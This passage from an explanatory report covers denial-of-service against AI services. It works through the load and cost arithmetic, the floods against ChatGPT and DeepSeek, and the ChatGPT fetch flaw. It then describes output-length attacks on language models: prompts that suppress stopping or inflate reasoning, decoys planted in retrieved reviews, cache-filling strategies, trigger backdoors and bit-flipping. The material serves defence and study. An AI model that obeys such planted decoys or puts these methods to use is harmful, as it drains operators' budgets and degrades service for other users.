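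The figure of 274 understates the problem, because longer answers also need more memory. On average, the 114 ordinary requests would hold 7,700 tokens each and the 160 long ones 15,400 each. Together they would need about 1,095 GB, or 3.4 times the pool. The server can run only as many as fit, so the queue grows for as long as the attack continues. The calculation is also slightly optimistic, because it assumes answers still arrive at 50 tokens a second when the batch is full.

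With more spare capacity, the pool can handle a much larger share of long requests. At ten requests a second, it is full once about one request in 900 is long. At six a second, it isn't full until about one in 70 is long.

Nie and colleagues combine memory and time in a single measure of load, which adds up the tokens a request holds in the cache at every step. Leaving out the small contribution from prefill, it is approximately:

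`load = input tokens × output tokens + (output tokens)² / 2`

The squared term makes long answers disproportionately expensive. With 1,000 tokens of input, increasing the answer from 200 tokens to 2,000 multiplies the load by 18, and increasing it to 20,000 multiplies the load by 1,000. The formula also leads to the highest rate of requests that a server can sustain:

`sustainable rate = pool size in tokens / (average load × seconds per step)`

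At 50 tokens a second, each step takes 0.02 seconds, so the company's server can sustain 10.6 ordinary requests a second. When 5% of the requests are long, it can sustain only 2.9. If requests arrive faster than the server can sustain, the queue grows without limit, whatever order the server handles them in.

Nie and colleagues tested the formula on an A100 accelerator running Llama-3-8B, with room for 131,000 tokens. In one test, it predicted that the server would handle 3.26 requests a second, and the server handled 3.39. The queue stayed short when one or three requests arrived each second, and grew steadily when five did. The prediction error stayed below 10% in all their tests, including one with eight accelerators.

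That is accurate enough for planning, but the tests didn't include an attacker who chose the request sizes. The proof that the queue stays stable also assumes each request is small compared with the pool. A 128,000-token request would take up 13% of the company's pool and lower the guaranteed rate by the same share.

### When extra work becomes an outage

An amplification factor states how many times more work an attacking request causes than an ordinary one, by a particular measure. A large factor doesn't always mean an outage. Gu and colleagues derive a condition from four quantities: the normal response time *T*, the deadline *D*, the share *f* of the normal time that the attacked stage takes, and the amplification factor *A* of that stage. The attack changes the response time to *T* × (1 + *f*(*A* − 1)), so the response misses its deadline only if:

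`A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f`

Suppose an answer normally takes 10 seconds, 8 of them in decode, and the application times out after 30 seconds. Then *D*/*T* is 3, *f* is 0.8 and the threshold is 3.5. An answer 3.5 times as long takes 28 seconds to decode and 2 seconds for everything else, for a total of 30 seconds. If decode took only 2 of the original 10 seconds, the threshold would be 11.

Measurements show the same dilution. Gu and colleagues cite SlowTrack, an attack on the cameras of self-driving cars that slowed the object-tracking stage by 453.8 times on average but the whole camera system by only 28.4 times.

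The condition assumes that the stages run one after another and that the attack changes only one of them. The second assumption often fails in real services because users share a queue. If other people's requests add a wait of 10 seconds, the normal response time in the example becomes 20 seconds and the threshold falls from 3.5 to 2.25. With a wait of 20 seconds, an ordinary answer reaches the deadline with no amplification. An attacker can therefore make honest customers' requests fail even if the attacker's own requests have no deadline.

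When a service is near full capacity, a moderate increase in work can cause much longer waits. In GateDrain, another attack that Gu and colleagues describe, a modified input makes a device send more of its work to a shared cloud service. Demand on the service rose by 2.16 times, and the response time within which 99% of legitimate requests finished rose by 2.26 to 12.8 times, depending on how the requests arrived.

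An existing cap can keep the amplification factor below the threshold. The 8 seconds of decoding in the example produce 400 tokens, so a cap of 1,200 tokens limits the factor to 3 and the response time to 26 seconds. No answer can then miss the deadline because of its length alone, but customers who legitimately need a longer answer will get an incomplete one. The cap also doesn't reduce prefill time. Default caps may be too high to help. Gu and colleagues cite a count in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation.

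A backlog of requests can prolong an outage after the attack ends. If the company's server stalls for one minute, 600 requests build up. The server can complete 10.6 requests a second while 10 new ones arrive, so it needs about 18 minutes to clear the backlog, if nobody resends a request. When the application stops waiting for an answer, it should cancel the request on the inference server, which may otherwise keep generating text that nobody will read.

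### What the same requests cost

A company that rents its model can do the same calculation in money. The illustrative figures below use prices published in late 2026, without discounts or taxes. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50.

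| Model | 7,400 tokens in, 600 out | 7,400 tokens in, 16,000 out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.083 | $0.70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.021 | $0.17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0010 | $0.0087 |

All of these models charge five times as much for output as for input, so the long answer costs 8.4 times as much as the ordinary one in every row. At ten requests a second, ordinary traffic to GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $18,000 a day. If 5% of the requests had long answers, the daily bill would rise by about $6,700, or 37%.

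The same traffic would be much harder on a company that runs the model on its own hardware. The traffic would need 3.4 times the memory pool, so a system that adds servers automatically would go from one copy of the model to four. Token prices don't depend on how long a request occupies memory. The table compares one long request with an ordinary one.

| Measure | Amplification factor |
|---|---|
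| Total tokens, and memory at the end of the request | 2.9 |
| Price at the rates above | 8.4 |
| Output tokens, and time in progress | 27 |
| Memory held over time | 53 |

Discounts for repeated text change the factor again. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input read from a cache. If 6,000 of the 7,400 input tokens qualify, the ordinary request on Claude Fable 5.2 costs 3.6 cents and the long one 65 cents, ignoring any charge for storing the text. Both requests cost less than before, but the factor rises from 8.4 to 18, so an operator should check the dollar cost as well as the factor.

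Settings that control how long a model reasons can matter as much as the prompt. Willison gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same drawing task at three effort levels, and the drawings cost 11.55, 17.70 and 88.71 cents. Each was a single run, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the results suggest that an application shouldn't let anonymous users choose the effort level.

The most expensive call a provider accepts can cost far more than any of these examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. For long inputs to that model, OpenAI charges $20 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. If those rates apply to the whole call and the window covers both input and output, a call that fills it costs about $28. One such call a minute would cost about $40,000 a day. If the application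 allowed at most 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a single call to GPT-6.2 Astra would cost at most 10.4 cents.

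## Floods of traffic against AI services

An attacker can also overload a service by sending enough traffic, even if each packet or request uses few resources. A volumetric attack fills the service's network links or connection tables with packets that no customer would send. A web-request flood sends complete, valid-looking requests to the login page, the model, or the API (the interface through which other programs use the service).

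### What each flood exhausts

Many volumetric attacks use reflection. The attacker sends small queries to open servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. The replies fill the link to the victim's data centre, and customers' packets can't get through. Reflection works with protocols that don't check the sender's address before replying, including common ones for looking up domain names (DNS) and setting clocks (NTP). Cloudflare (2026), a company that sells protection against such attacks, describes one protocol whose replies are tens to hundreds of times larger than the queries.

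Other attacks need much less traffic. A server or firewall keeps a table of open connections, and an attacker can fill it by starting many connections without completing them. In a DNS flood, the attacker overloads the name servers that tell browsers where to find the service, so new visitors can't reach it even if it is running normally.

Volumetric traffic is fairly easy to recognise. For example, a chat service doesn't need thousands of replies from time servers, so a network can drop them all. It has to drop them upstream, because a firewall in the data centre can discard packets only after they have crossed the congested link.

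Web requests are harder to block. The sender can't forge an address, because it has to complete a connection, but it can route requests through proxies, which are other machines that forward traffic. Each request may look exactly like a customer's. A login attempt makes the service check a password, which is a deliberately slow calculation, and a chat message takes a place in the queue for the accelerators.

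The company's server in the earlier load calculation could sustain 10.6 ordinary requests a second. An attacker with 2,000 proxies could exceed that rate if each proxy sent one request every three minutes, and many customers send requests more often than that. Even if the attacker supplied all 7,400 input tokens in each request, or about 30 kilobytes of text, the traffic would stay below 3 megabits per second (Mbps). Cloudflare says a volumetric attack of 100 Mbps can overwhelm an ordinary server. A limit per address strict enough to stop this flood would also block legitimate customers, especially in offices and on mobile networks where many people share an address.

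### ChatGPT in November 2023

OpenAI began investigating a problem with ChatGPT and its API at 12:03 Pacific time on 8 November 2023. According to OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), its engineers applied a fix within 40 minutes, but the outages returned. That evening the company attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". About 25 hours after the incident began, OpenAI declared it over, without naming an attacker.

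The group Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on the messaging service Telegram the same day, citing OpenAI's interest in investing in Israel. Bloomberg could not verify the claim, according to its report in Insurance Journal (2023). Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the group also claimed responsibility for a ChatGPT outage of about 40 minutes in December, while the outage was still going on. Such a claim is weak evidence that the group caused the outage, since anyone can see that a popular service is down.

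The FBI provided better evidence. In *Affidavit*, a sworn statement of March 2024, Special Agent Elliott Peterson writes that Anonymous Sudan attacked OpenAI in November 2023 and demanded that it change its chatbot's behaviour and dismiss its head of research. Peterson had obtained logs from the server that controlled the group's attack tool, which recorded more than 35,000 attacks in about a year. Peterson matched attacks from the administrator's account to many that the group had claimed, but doesn't specify whether the attack on OpenAI was one of them. The affidavit also cites interviews with employees of PayPal and Microsoft, but none with employees of OpenAI. The attribution is therefore probable, though the most direct evidence for it isn't public. The group's own posts are unreliable. In March 2024 it included a screenshot of a Facebook outage among its claims of attacks, but Peterson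 heard through a third party that Facebook's problems were internal.

In October 2024, US prosecutors announced charges against two Sudanese brothers accused of running the group. CBS News reports that the prosecutors listed ChatGPT among its targets. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that the FBI saw the prominent attacks as advertising for a service that let customers launch up to 100 attacks a day for $150. The group rented cloud servers and sent its traffic through open proxies, which hid the source. It typically flooded API endpoints, the addresses where a service accepts requests from programs.

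### DeepSeek in January 2025

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and drew worldwide attention. A week later it limited new registrations, blaming "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services. Existing users could still log in, but for a time people without a Chinese phone number could not register. The company did not respond to questions about the source of the attacks, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after 'large-scale malicious attacks'*.

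*The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, lists two waves of reflection attacks on DeepSeek's chat service and three on its API between 20 and 27 January. The API attacks lasted 35 minutes on average, and the chat attacks more than an hour. Another Chinese security company, XLab, also saw reflection attacks in that period, according to *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. XLab found that on 27 and 28 January the attackers switched mainly to web requests sent through proxies. These requests imitated normal users and disrupted registration. XLab counted hundreds to thousands of source addresses. Password-guessing attacks accompanied the flood.

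These observations support DeepSeek's claim that someone attacked it, but they don't establish how much of the outage the attacks caused. DeepSeek's API platform was still unavailable on 29 January, long after the attack waves that NSFOCUS timed. Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, suggested in SC Magazine UK that DeepSeek might have been unable to handle legitimate demand and presented the failure as an attack. Attacks and legitimate demand may both have contributed to the outage.

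There is much less evidence about who was responsible. NSFOCUS traced 20% of the attack infrastructure to the United States, 17% to the United Kingdom and 9% to Australia. But in a reflection attack, the victim sees the locations of the servers that sent the replies, and the attacker may be anywhere. XLab traced the password-guessing to US addresses, but half of them were exits of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

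Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* reports that XLab also found two botnets for hire, HailBot and RapperBot, joining the attacks at the end of January. A botnet is a network of infected devices under an attacker's control. US prosecutors charged RapperBot's alleged administrator in August 2025, but CBS News' *Oregon man accused of operating powerful "Rapper Bot" blamed for massive cyberattacks* says the Justice Department did not disclose specific victims. The attack records described by Krebs on Security (2025) start in April 2025, too late to confirm RapperBot's link to the DeepSeek attacks. The evidence for that link therefore comes from XLab alone, and even if XLab is right, its finding does not show who paid for the attack.

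An outage alone is weak evidence of a flood. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the three services had overlapping failures on 3 September 2026 and that their providers identified no common cause.

### How large the attacks are

The table compares figures from Cloudflare (2026) for the first half of 2026 with those for the third quarter. The requests per second are averages calculated from Cloudflare's totals.

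| Measure | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network-layer attacks per hour | 5,343 | 8,226 |
| Network-layer attacks above 1 terabit per second (Tbps) | 935 | 251 |
| Web requests blocked as part of floods | 29.6 trillion | 14.4 trillion |
| The same, per second | 1.9 million | 1.8 million |

Network-layer attacks, which include volumetric attacks, became more frequent in the third quarter, but very large ones became rarer. Cloudflare suggests that police action against four large botnets may explain the drop in very large attacks. Most attacks were small and brief, with 98% staying below 1 gigabit per second and 96% ending within ten minutes. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* gives a record of 31.4 terabits per second.

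Cloudflare counts only the attack traffic it blocked on its own network, which it says protects more than 20% of the web. Its counts can rise because Cloudflare gains customers, or because attackers send many short bursts instead of one long attack. It counts network-layer attacks as events but web floods as individual requests, so the two can't be added or compared directly. The figures also don't show how many attacks would have caused an outage without protection.

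Cloudflare (2025) reports that attack traffic against AI companies rose by "as much as 347%" from August to September 2025, to about 4.5 times the August level. The size of that rise depends heavily on how quiet August was, and a few large attacks could account for it. Cloudflare's report on the third quarter of 2026 gives no comparable figure, so there is little basis for claiming that AI companies are now attacked more than other businesses.

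### Stopping a flood before it reaches the model

An operator should first put the service behind a distributed edge network, a set of data centres in many cities that accept traffic for the same address. Internet routing sends each packet to a nearby site, so a worldwide flood is divided among many sites that can each discard their share. Cloudflare has 500 Tbps of capacity in more than 330 cities, about 16 times the record attack. But that averages only 1.5 Tbps per city, and attack traffic can be concentrated geographically. In the second quarter of 2026, 21.4% of the flood requests Cloudflare blocked came from Brazil.

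This protection needs to run all the time. Cloudflare has seen record-breaking attacks that lasted only 35 seconds, which is too short for an engineer to read an alert and switch the protection on. The name servers need protection too, because DNS-based attacks made up 34.3% of network-layer attacks in the first half of 2026.

An edge network helps a chat service less than it helps an ordinary website, because it can answer many requests for web pages from stored copies, but a model has to generate most chat answers afresh. The appliance shop can serve its help articles from the edge and keep them available while the assistant is down. The shop should also check that the edge network passes on partial answers as they arrive and doesn't cut off slow ones.

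An edge network is of little use if attackers can bypass it and reach the origin servers, the machines that run the service, so the operator has to hide them. DeepSeek changed its public addresses on 28 January, and NSFOCUS recorded new attacks about 13 hours later. Anyone could find the new addresses by looking up DeepSeek's domain names again. With an edge network, the domain names lead to the edge, and the origin accepts connections only from the edge. The operator should give the origin a new address after moving the service behind the edge, because old DNS records may reveal the previous one. The origin should also check a certificate that identifies the operator's own edge configuration, since an attacker might be another customer of the same edge company.

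The gateway should then start with the checks that take the least computation. It can almost instantly reject a request that is oversized or lacks an API key, whereas the ordinary answer in the load calculation takes 12 seconds to generate. A safety filter that is itself a language model should run only after these checks. The shop lets customers chat without logging in, so its gateway could require a short-lived signed pass that the website issues to each visitor.

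A valid account doesn't prove good intentions. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a campaign to distil its model, which means training another model on its answers. The campaign was meant to copy the model rather than disrupt the service, but an attacker with that many accounts could also send a flood of authenticated requests. Operators therefore still need to limit how many tokens each account can use.

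Before issuing a pass, the website can challenge suspect clients, for example by having the browser run a short program or solve a small puzzle. This takes little computing work for one visitor but adds up for an attacker sending thousands of requests. An attacker who controls real browsers can still get through, and people with old devices or accessibility software may fail the challenge. Programs that call the API usually can't complete a browser challenge, so they need a separate address that checks API keys instead.

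Login and status pages should run separately from model serving. If the gateway can verify a customer's existing login token without contacting the login system, a flood of login attempts won't interrupt people who are already chatting. Engineers should still watch the login logs during a flood, given the password-guessing at DeepSeek. A different company should host the status page, under a domain name that doesn't depend on the attacked name servers, so that customers can read it during an outage.

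### How automatic scaling turns an outage into a bill

Suppose an attacker sends 100 ordinary-looking requests a second to the company's server, on top of the usual ten. Each copy of the model handles 10.6 requests a second, so the company would need 11 copies instead of one. At an assumed price of $25 an hour per copy, the ten extra copies would cost $6,000 a day. A company that rents GPT-6.2 Sol by the token would pay about $180,000 a day for the attacker's requests at the rates given earlier, unless its provider's limits stopped them.

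The extra machines may not even prevent the outage. A new copy of the model can take minutes to load its 140 GB of weights, and most attacks end within ten minutes, so the company may pay for machines that become ready after the flood is over. It should set a maximum number of copies and add copies only in response to requests that have passed the gateway's checks. Once the service reaches the maximum, it can turn off optional features or give shorter answers, in line with OWASP's advice to preserve partial functionality under heavy load.

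### When an AI service floods someone else

AI services also fetch web pages for their users, and an attacker can direct those fetches at someone else's site. In January 2025, the German security researcher Benjamin Flesch described such a flaw in ChatGPT. According to the advisory, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025), one of ChatGPT's endpoints accepted a list of web addresses and immediately sent a request to each from OpenAI's servers. The endpoint didn't require a login, limit the length of the list or remove duplicates. OpenAI also didn't limit simultaneous requests to the same site.

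An attacker could therefore turn one request into many while hiding behind OpenAI's addresses. Thomas Claburn of The Register gives a range of 20 to 5,000 or more requests, which may or may not be enough to take a particular site offline. Dataconomy's *Can ChatGPT be used for DDoS attacks?* (2025) puts the upper figure at 5,000 requests per second. Cloudflare classes a web flood as "hyper-volumetric" at a million per second, 200 times that rate, but 5,000 could still overwhelm a small site. The site's owner could block OpenAI's crawler, but the connection attempts would continue, and ChatGPT users would lose access to the site.

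Flesch tried to report the flaw to OpenAI, Microsoft and Cloudflare through several channels but had received no useful response by 10 January. OpenAI had addressed it by 22 January, according to Flesch's account in *'Severe' bug in ChatGPT's API could be used to DDoS websites* (Johnson, 2025). Qrator's *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* adds that OpenAI did so by disabling the endpoint.

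Any tool that fetches web addresses needs protection against this kind of abuse. It should accept only a short list of addresses, convert them to a standard form and remove duplicates. An attacker can still make each copy look different by adding meaningless text to the address, so the service also has to limit fetches per target site. All users and servers must share that limit, or an attacker could get around it by spreading requests over many accounts. At five fetches a second, a list of 5,000 addresses on one site would take almost 17 minutes to process, so the service should discard the excess instead of queuing it. It should also slow down when a site returns errors or a request to wait. Several domain names can lead to the same machine, so a second, higher limit per network address is useful, with exceptions for large hosting companies that serve many unrelated sites from one address.

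## Requests that keep a model generating

An attacker who can't flood a service with requests can still slow it down, or run up its bill, with a few requests that make the model generate far more output than usual.

### How an answer ends

A model generates an answer one token at a time, without a length fixed in advance. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including an end-of-sequence token that marks the end of the answer. According to *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), generation stops when the model produces this token or when the answer reaches a preset limit. An output-length attack delays the end-of-sequence token so that the answer continues until it reaches the limit.

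A small change in probability can make a large difference. Suppose the chance of stopping is the same at every step. If that chance is *q* and the limit is *B* tokens, then:

`average length = (1 − (1 − q)^B) / q`

If a model has a 1 in 400 chance of ending its answer at each token, answers average about 400 tokens. If an attack lowers that chance to 1 in 16,000, they average about 10,100 tokens under a limit of 16,000, but only 1,880 under a limit of 2,000. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the same calculation to derive a minimum average length for attacked answers.

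In a real model, the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which stops generation, changes at every step. It is tiny in the middle of a sentence and high after a conclusion. An attacker can therefore lower this probability directly or give the model a task that keeps it from reaching a conclusion.

### Sponge examples

Researchers studied such attacks before chat services became popular. In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. Some chips save work by skipping zeros in a network's intermediate results, and a sponge example leaves few to skip. Gu and colleagues compare such attacks to older ones in which a carefully chosen input makes an ordinary program run as slowly as possible.

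*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces research on lengthening a model's output to two attacks on translation software, TranSlowDown in 2021 and NMTSloth in 2022. Both made small changes to the input sentence that delayed the end-of-sentence token until the translation approached its maximum length.

Not all of these early methods work on current chat models. According to Li and colleagues, some sponge examples exploited a component that most of these models lack, and newer ways of splitting text into tokens have made models less sensitive to altered spelling. But models still typically generate one token at a time until they produce a stop token, and later attacks exploit that.

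### Long answers and loops

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of excessive answer. In one, the model stays on task and would still stop normally, but it adds detail that nobody needs. In the other, it repeats itself or wanders off the task, and its normal stopping behaviour breaks down. Repetition tends to sustain itself because each repeated passage makes another more likely. A simple program can detect repeated words, but it can't easily tell a needlessly long explanation from a useful one.

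Ordinary requests can be enough to keep a model generating. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) tested nine kinds of plain-language request, such as asking for an enormous list or the full text of an old book. They sent them to six open models and three commercial ones (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), with a limit of 5,000 tokens. For each kind, they ran 100 prompts four times and compared the answers with responses to prompts from a public collection of ordinary conversations.

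All nine models wrote longer answers to the demanding requests. The answers most often reached the limit when a request specified a huge length or called for text that breaks into unusually many tokens. GPT-5 and several open models sometimes declined a request and then wrote nearly 5,000 tokens anyway.

Feiglin and colleagues also tried adding a reminder to be concise. It shortened the answers to most kinds of demanding request, but it could also make answers to ordinary questions less complete. Gemini's average answer to ordinary questions fell from 647 to 51 tokens, and the share of complete answers fell from 93% to 55%. GPT-5's answers remained just as complete, but their average length fell only from 1,933 to 1,365 tokens.

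The Engorgio attack directly targets the end-of-sequence token. The attacker uses a copy of the model's weights to find a prompt that makes the token less likely, so the method mainly threatens models that anyone can download. Feiglin and colleagues cite increases of 2 to 13 times in output length. When Miao and colleagues reran Engorgio on three other models and three sets of maths problems, answers were only 1.2 to 3.6 times their normal length. The different models may explain part of the gap. Miao and colleagues were also proposing a rival attack, so they had little reason to tune Engorgio carefully.

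ThinkTrap adjusts a prompt using only the length of the model's answers, so it doesn't need the model's weights. Li and colleagues tested it on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with 20-token prompts and a limit of 4,096 output tokens. They compared it with hard open-ended questions, the same questions with a request for more detail, and two methods that search for words that lengthen the answer. ThinkTrap did best on seven of the eight models when the search budget was small.

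On four of the models, ThinkTrap needed at most 10,000 tokens to find a prompt that reached the 4,096-token limit. That is enough for only two full-length answers, so the limit can't have been hard to reach on those models. The search cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek R1 and 10 cents on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A prompt tuned for one model often fails on another. Li and colleagues tuned prompts for a small DeepSeek model and found that most unrelated models answered them in fewer than 800 tokens. Models whose final stage of training used the same data as the DeepSeek model's were much more vulnerable, and many of their answers passed 4,096 tokens. An operator under attack might therefore gain some time by switching to an unrelated model, but switching to a closely related one might not help.

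Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, doesn't reliably help either. Higher temperatures lengthened the answers in ThinkTrap's tests. But in Miao and colleagues' tests of Chatter Attack, answers produced under attack got shorter, from an average of 14,984 tokens at a temperature of 0.2 to 8,356 at 1.0.

### Long hidden reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Many services hide these steps or show only a summary, but the inference server still generates every token. A customer may receive two lines of text that took 20,000 tokens to produce. A check on the length of the visible answer would miss this, so the operator has to count reasoning tokens as well.

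In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that cause very long reasoning. They tested the prompts on seven open models and three commercial ones (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3). The models produced an average of 18,759 tokens, 35% more than with the next-best attack. This was six to seven times as many as for an ordinary question, and 287 times the length of the attacker's prompt.

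To estimate the harm to other users, Liu and colleagues simulated a service with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, in which attacks made up 10% of the traffic. The attacks took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. If the 10% refers to requests, each attack took about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary request, which is more than twice the ratio of their token counts. Later tokens in a long answer take longer to generate, which could explain some of the gap, but the simulated attacks may also have been longer than average.

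Chatter Attack, from November 2026, adds a short prefix to a question so that the model begins its reasoning in doubt and keeps reconsidering. Miao and colleagues tested it on three open models with a limit of 16,384 tokens. On a set of primary-school maths problems, the average output of a small DeepSeek model rose 31.5-fold, from 424 tokens to 13,346. The share of correct answers fell from 99.4% to 70.4%, mainly because many answers reached the limit before the model gave a result.

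The effect was much smaller on the other two open models, QwQ-32b and gpt-oss-20b, whose outputs on the same problems were 3.3 and 7.8 times their normal length. Prefixes tuned on local models also transferred poorly to commercial services, where DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 wrote between 1.2 and 2.7 times as much as usual. A version of the attack designed for models whose weights the attacker can't see did better on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, multiplying the output by 12 on the primary-school problems and by 2.6 to 3.2 on three harder sets of tasks.

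### Filling the memory that users share

A very long answer doesn't necessarily delay other users. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a vLLM server running Qwen3-8B with LoopLLM, an attack that makes the model repeat itself. Even when attacks made up 50 to 75% of requests, other users waited 3 to 5.7% longer for the first token and about 7% longer for each later token.

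The effect is small because continuous batching lets ordinary requests enter and leave the batch while the model is still generating the attack's long answer. This protection lasts only until the KV cache is full, as in the earlier load calculation.

Wang and colleagues propose an attack called Fill and Squeeze, which is designed to bring the server to that point and keep it there. The attacker first sends requests with long answers until the cache is nearly full. By default, vLLM admits waiting requests in order of arrival, so one that doesn't fit also holds up smaller ones behind it. The attacker then adds small requests, and the server has to interrupt answers in progress to free memory. Restoring an interrupted answer's cache can take far more work than processing the attacker's few extra tokens.

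The attacker can't see the server's memory but can estimate how full it is from the delay between tokens, which grows for every user as the cache fills.

In tests on one accelerator with ordinary-text prompts, Fill and Squeeze raised other users' average wait for the first token from 0.15 to 11 seconds on Qwen3-8B, from 0.13 to 98 seconds on Gemma 3 12B, and from 0.08 to 5.3 seconds on a small DeepSeek model. Each run's tokens cost less than a dollar at the prices Wang and colleagues assumed.

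Wang and colleagues overstate their case, however, when they call output-length attacks largely ineffective against modern servers. In their own test on the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack, an existing attack that lengthens reasoning, raised the wait to 13.3 seconds without the new strategy. The server interrupted answers 773 times during the test, so the long answers had evidently filled the memory by themselves. An operator should therefore check how full the cache gets under normal load, whatever kind of prompt an attacker might use.

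Spreading the model over four accelerators instead of two added spare capacity and greatly reduced the delays, and with eight the attack failed. The attack cost 40% less during busy periods, because ordinary customers filled part of the memory.

The tests used vLLM's default settings, with no memory quota per customer and no input filter. The attacker's method of estimating memory use also had to be trained on a matching model and hardware, which an outsider may not have. Quotas, fairer queueing and hard caps on output would each weaken the attack. Sending the output in larger blocks would hide the delays between tokens, making it harder for the attacker to estimate memory use.

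Two other studies measured delays on the researchers' own servers. Miao and colleagues sent a vLLM server traffic that was 10% Chatter Attack requests. The average wait for the first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, an increase no customer would notice, and output slowed from 79 to 60 tokens per second. Requests used only about 17% of the cache on average, so the server was far from full.

Li and colleagues caused much more damage with ThinkTrap. They sent ten prompts a minute to a server with four older graphics cards and exhausted its memory after about 80 prompts, and many requests then failed. The server ran a general-purpose library instead of a dedicated inference server, so this result is a poor guide to how a service running vLLM would behave. In a separate test, they brought down a 70-billion-parameter model running on eight Huawei accelerators with dedicated serving software.

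### Who pays and what a defence can see

If attackers send the prompts themselves, who bears the cost depends on how the service charges. On an API billed by the token, attackers pay for their own output, and other customers suffer the delays. Liu and colleagues point out that on a flat-rate subscription or a free tier, the provider bears nearly all the extra cost. The appliance shop is worse off, because it pays a provider for every token that anonymous visitors use.

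In these cases, the gateway can inspect the prompt and add up each account's usage. Filters for strange text may catch an Engorgio prompt, but prompts from ReasoningBomb read like ordinary questions. An attacker may also spread the requests over many accounts. Attacks hidden in images are harder for text filters to detect, and Feiglin and colleagues cite one that added invisible tokens to a normal-looking answer, increasing output by up to 19.2 times.

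An attack can also arrive in a document that the application retrieves. OverThink, for example, places a decoy problem in such a document, and the model works on the decoy while answering the user's question. Feiglin and colleagues cite slowdowns of 18 times on FreshQA and 46 times on SQuAD, two sets of test questions, across commercial and open reasoning models. When Miao and colleagues reran four variants of OverThink on maths problems with three open models, the outputs ranged from about half to seven times their normal length. These results suggest that the effect varies a great deal, though they don't refute the larger figures, because the models and tasks were different.

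In the shop's case, a stranger could put a decoy in a product review. When a customer later asks about kettles, `search_help` returns the review and the shop pays for the extra reasoning. Filtering the customer's message wouldn't help because the message is harmless, and limiting the customer's account would penalise the wrong person. The shop would have a better chance of finding the cause if it logged which documents entered each request and how many tokens the model used, then looked for a review that appears repeatedly in expensive conversations.

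Miao and colleagues note that an untrustworthy company that resells access to a model could add similar text to its customers' requests. The customers would pay for the extra tokens, and their own copies of the prompts would look normal.

Poisoned training data can make a model keep generating, either all the time or only when a trigger appears in the input. Zhang and colleagues list BadReasoner and BadThink as attacks that plant such triggers in reasoning models. The risk is greatest for a team that fine-tunes a model on outside data or downloads one that a stranger has fine-tuned. Whoever runs the model pays for the extra output. Measuring answer lengths before release should catch a model that rarely stops, but testers who don't know the trigger will probably miss a model that keeps generating only when triggered.

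An attacker who can alter the model's weights can keep it generating without any special input. BitHydra, another attack that Feiglin and colleagues describe, flips a small number of bits in the weights so that the model almost never produces the end-of-sequence token. Blocking an account doesn't help, because everyone's answers get longer. Checking the weight file against a trusted hash can reveal changes to the file, but not changes made in memory after the server loaded it. If unexplained long answers suddenly affect all users, the operator should reload the weights from a trusted copy.

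### Comparing the results

The table gives the main results with the quantity that each factor measures. "Normal" means the same model without the attack.

| Attack | Reported by | Tested on | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding plain requests | Feiglin and colleagues | Six open and three commercial models, limit 5,000 tokens | Output compared with ordinary conversation | Longer on all nine |
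| Engorgio | Feiglin and colleagues, citing the original study | Models with accessible weights | Increase in output length | 2 to 13 times |
| Engorgio, rerun | Miao and colleagues | Three open models, limit 16,384 | Output compared with normal | 1.2 to 3.6 times |
| OverThink | Feiglin and colleagues, citing the original study | Commercial and open reasoning models | Slowdown caused by a decoy in outside text | 18 and 46 times |
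| ThinkTrap | Li and colleagues | Eight models through online services, limit 4,096 | Output as a share of the limit | Up to the full limit |
| ReasoningBomb | Liu and colleagues | Seven open and three commercial models | Output compared with the attacker's prompt | 287 times |
| ReasoningBomb | Liu and colleagues | The same ten models | Output compared with ordinary questions | 6 to 7 times |
| Chatter Attack | Miao and colleagues | Three open models, limit 16,384 | Output compared with normal | Up to 31.5 times |
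| Chatter Attack | Miao and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, o3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro through online services | Output compared with normal | 1.2 to 12 times |
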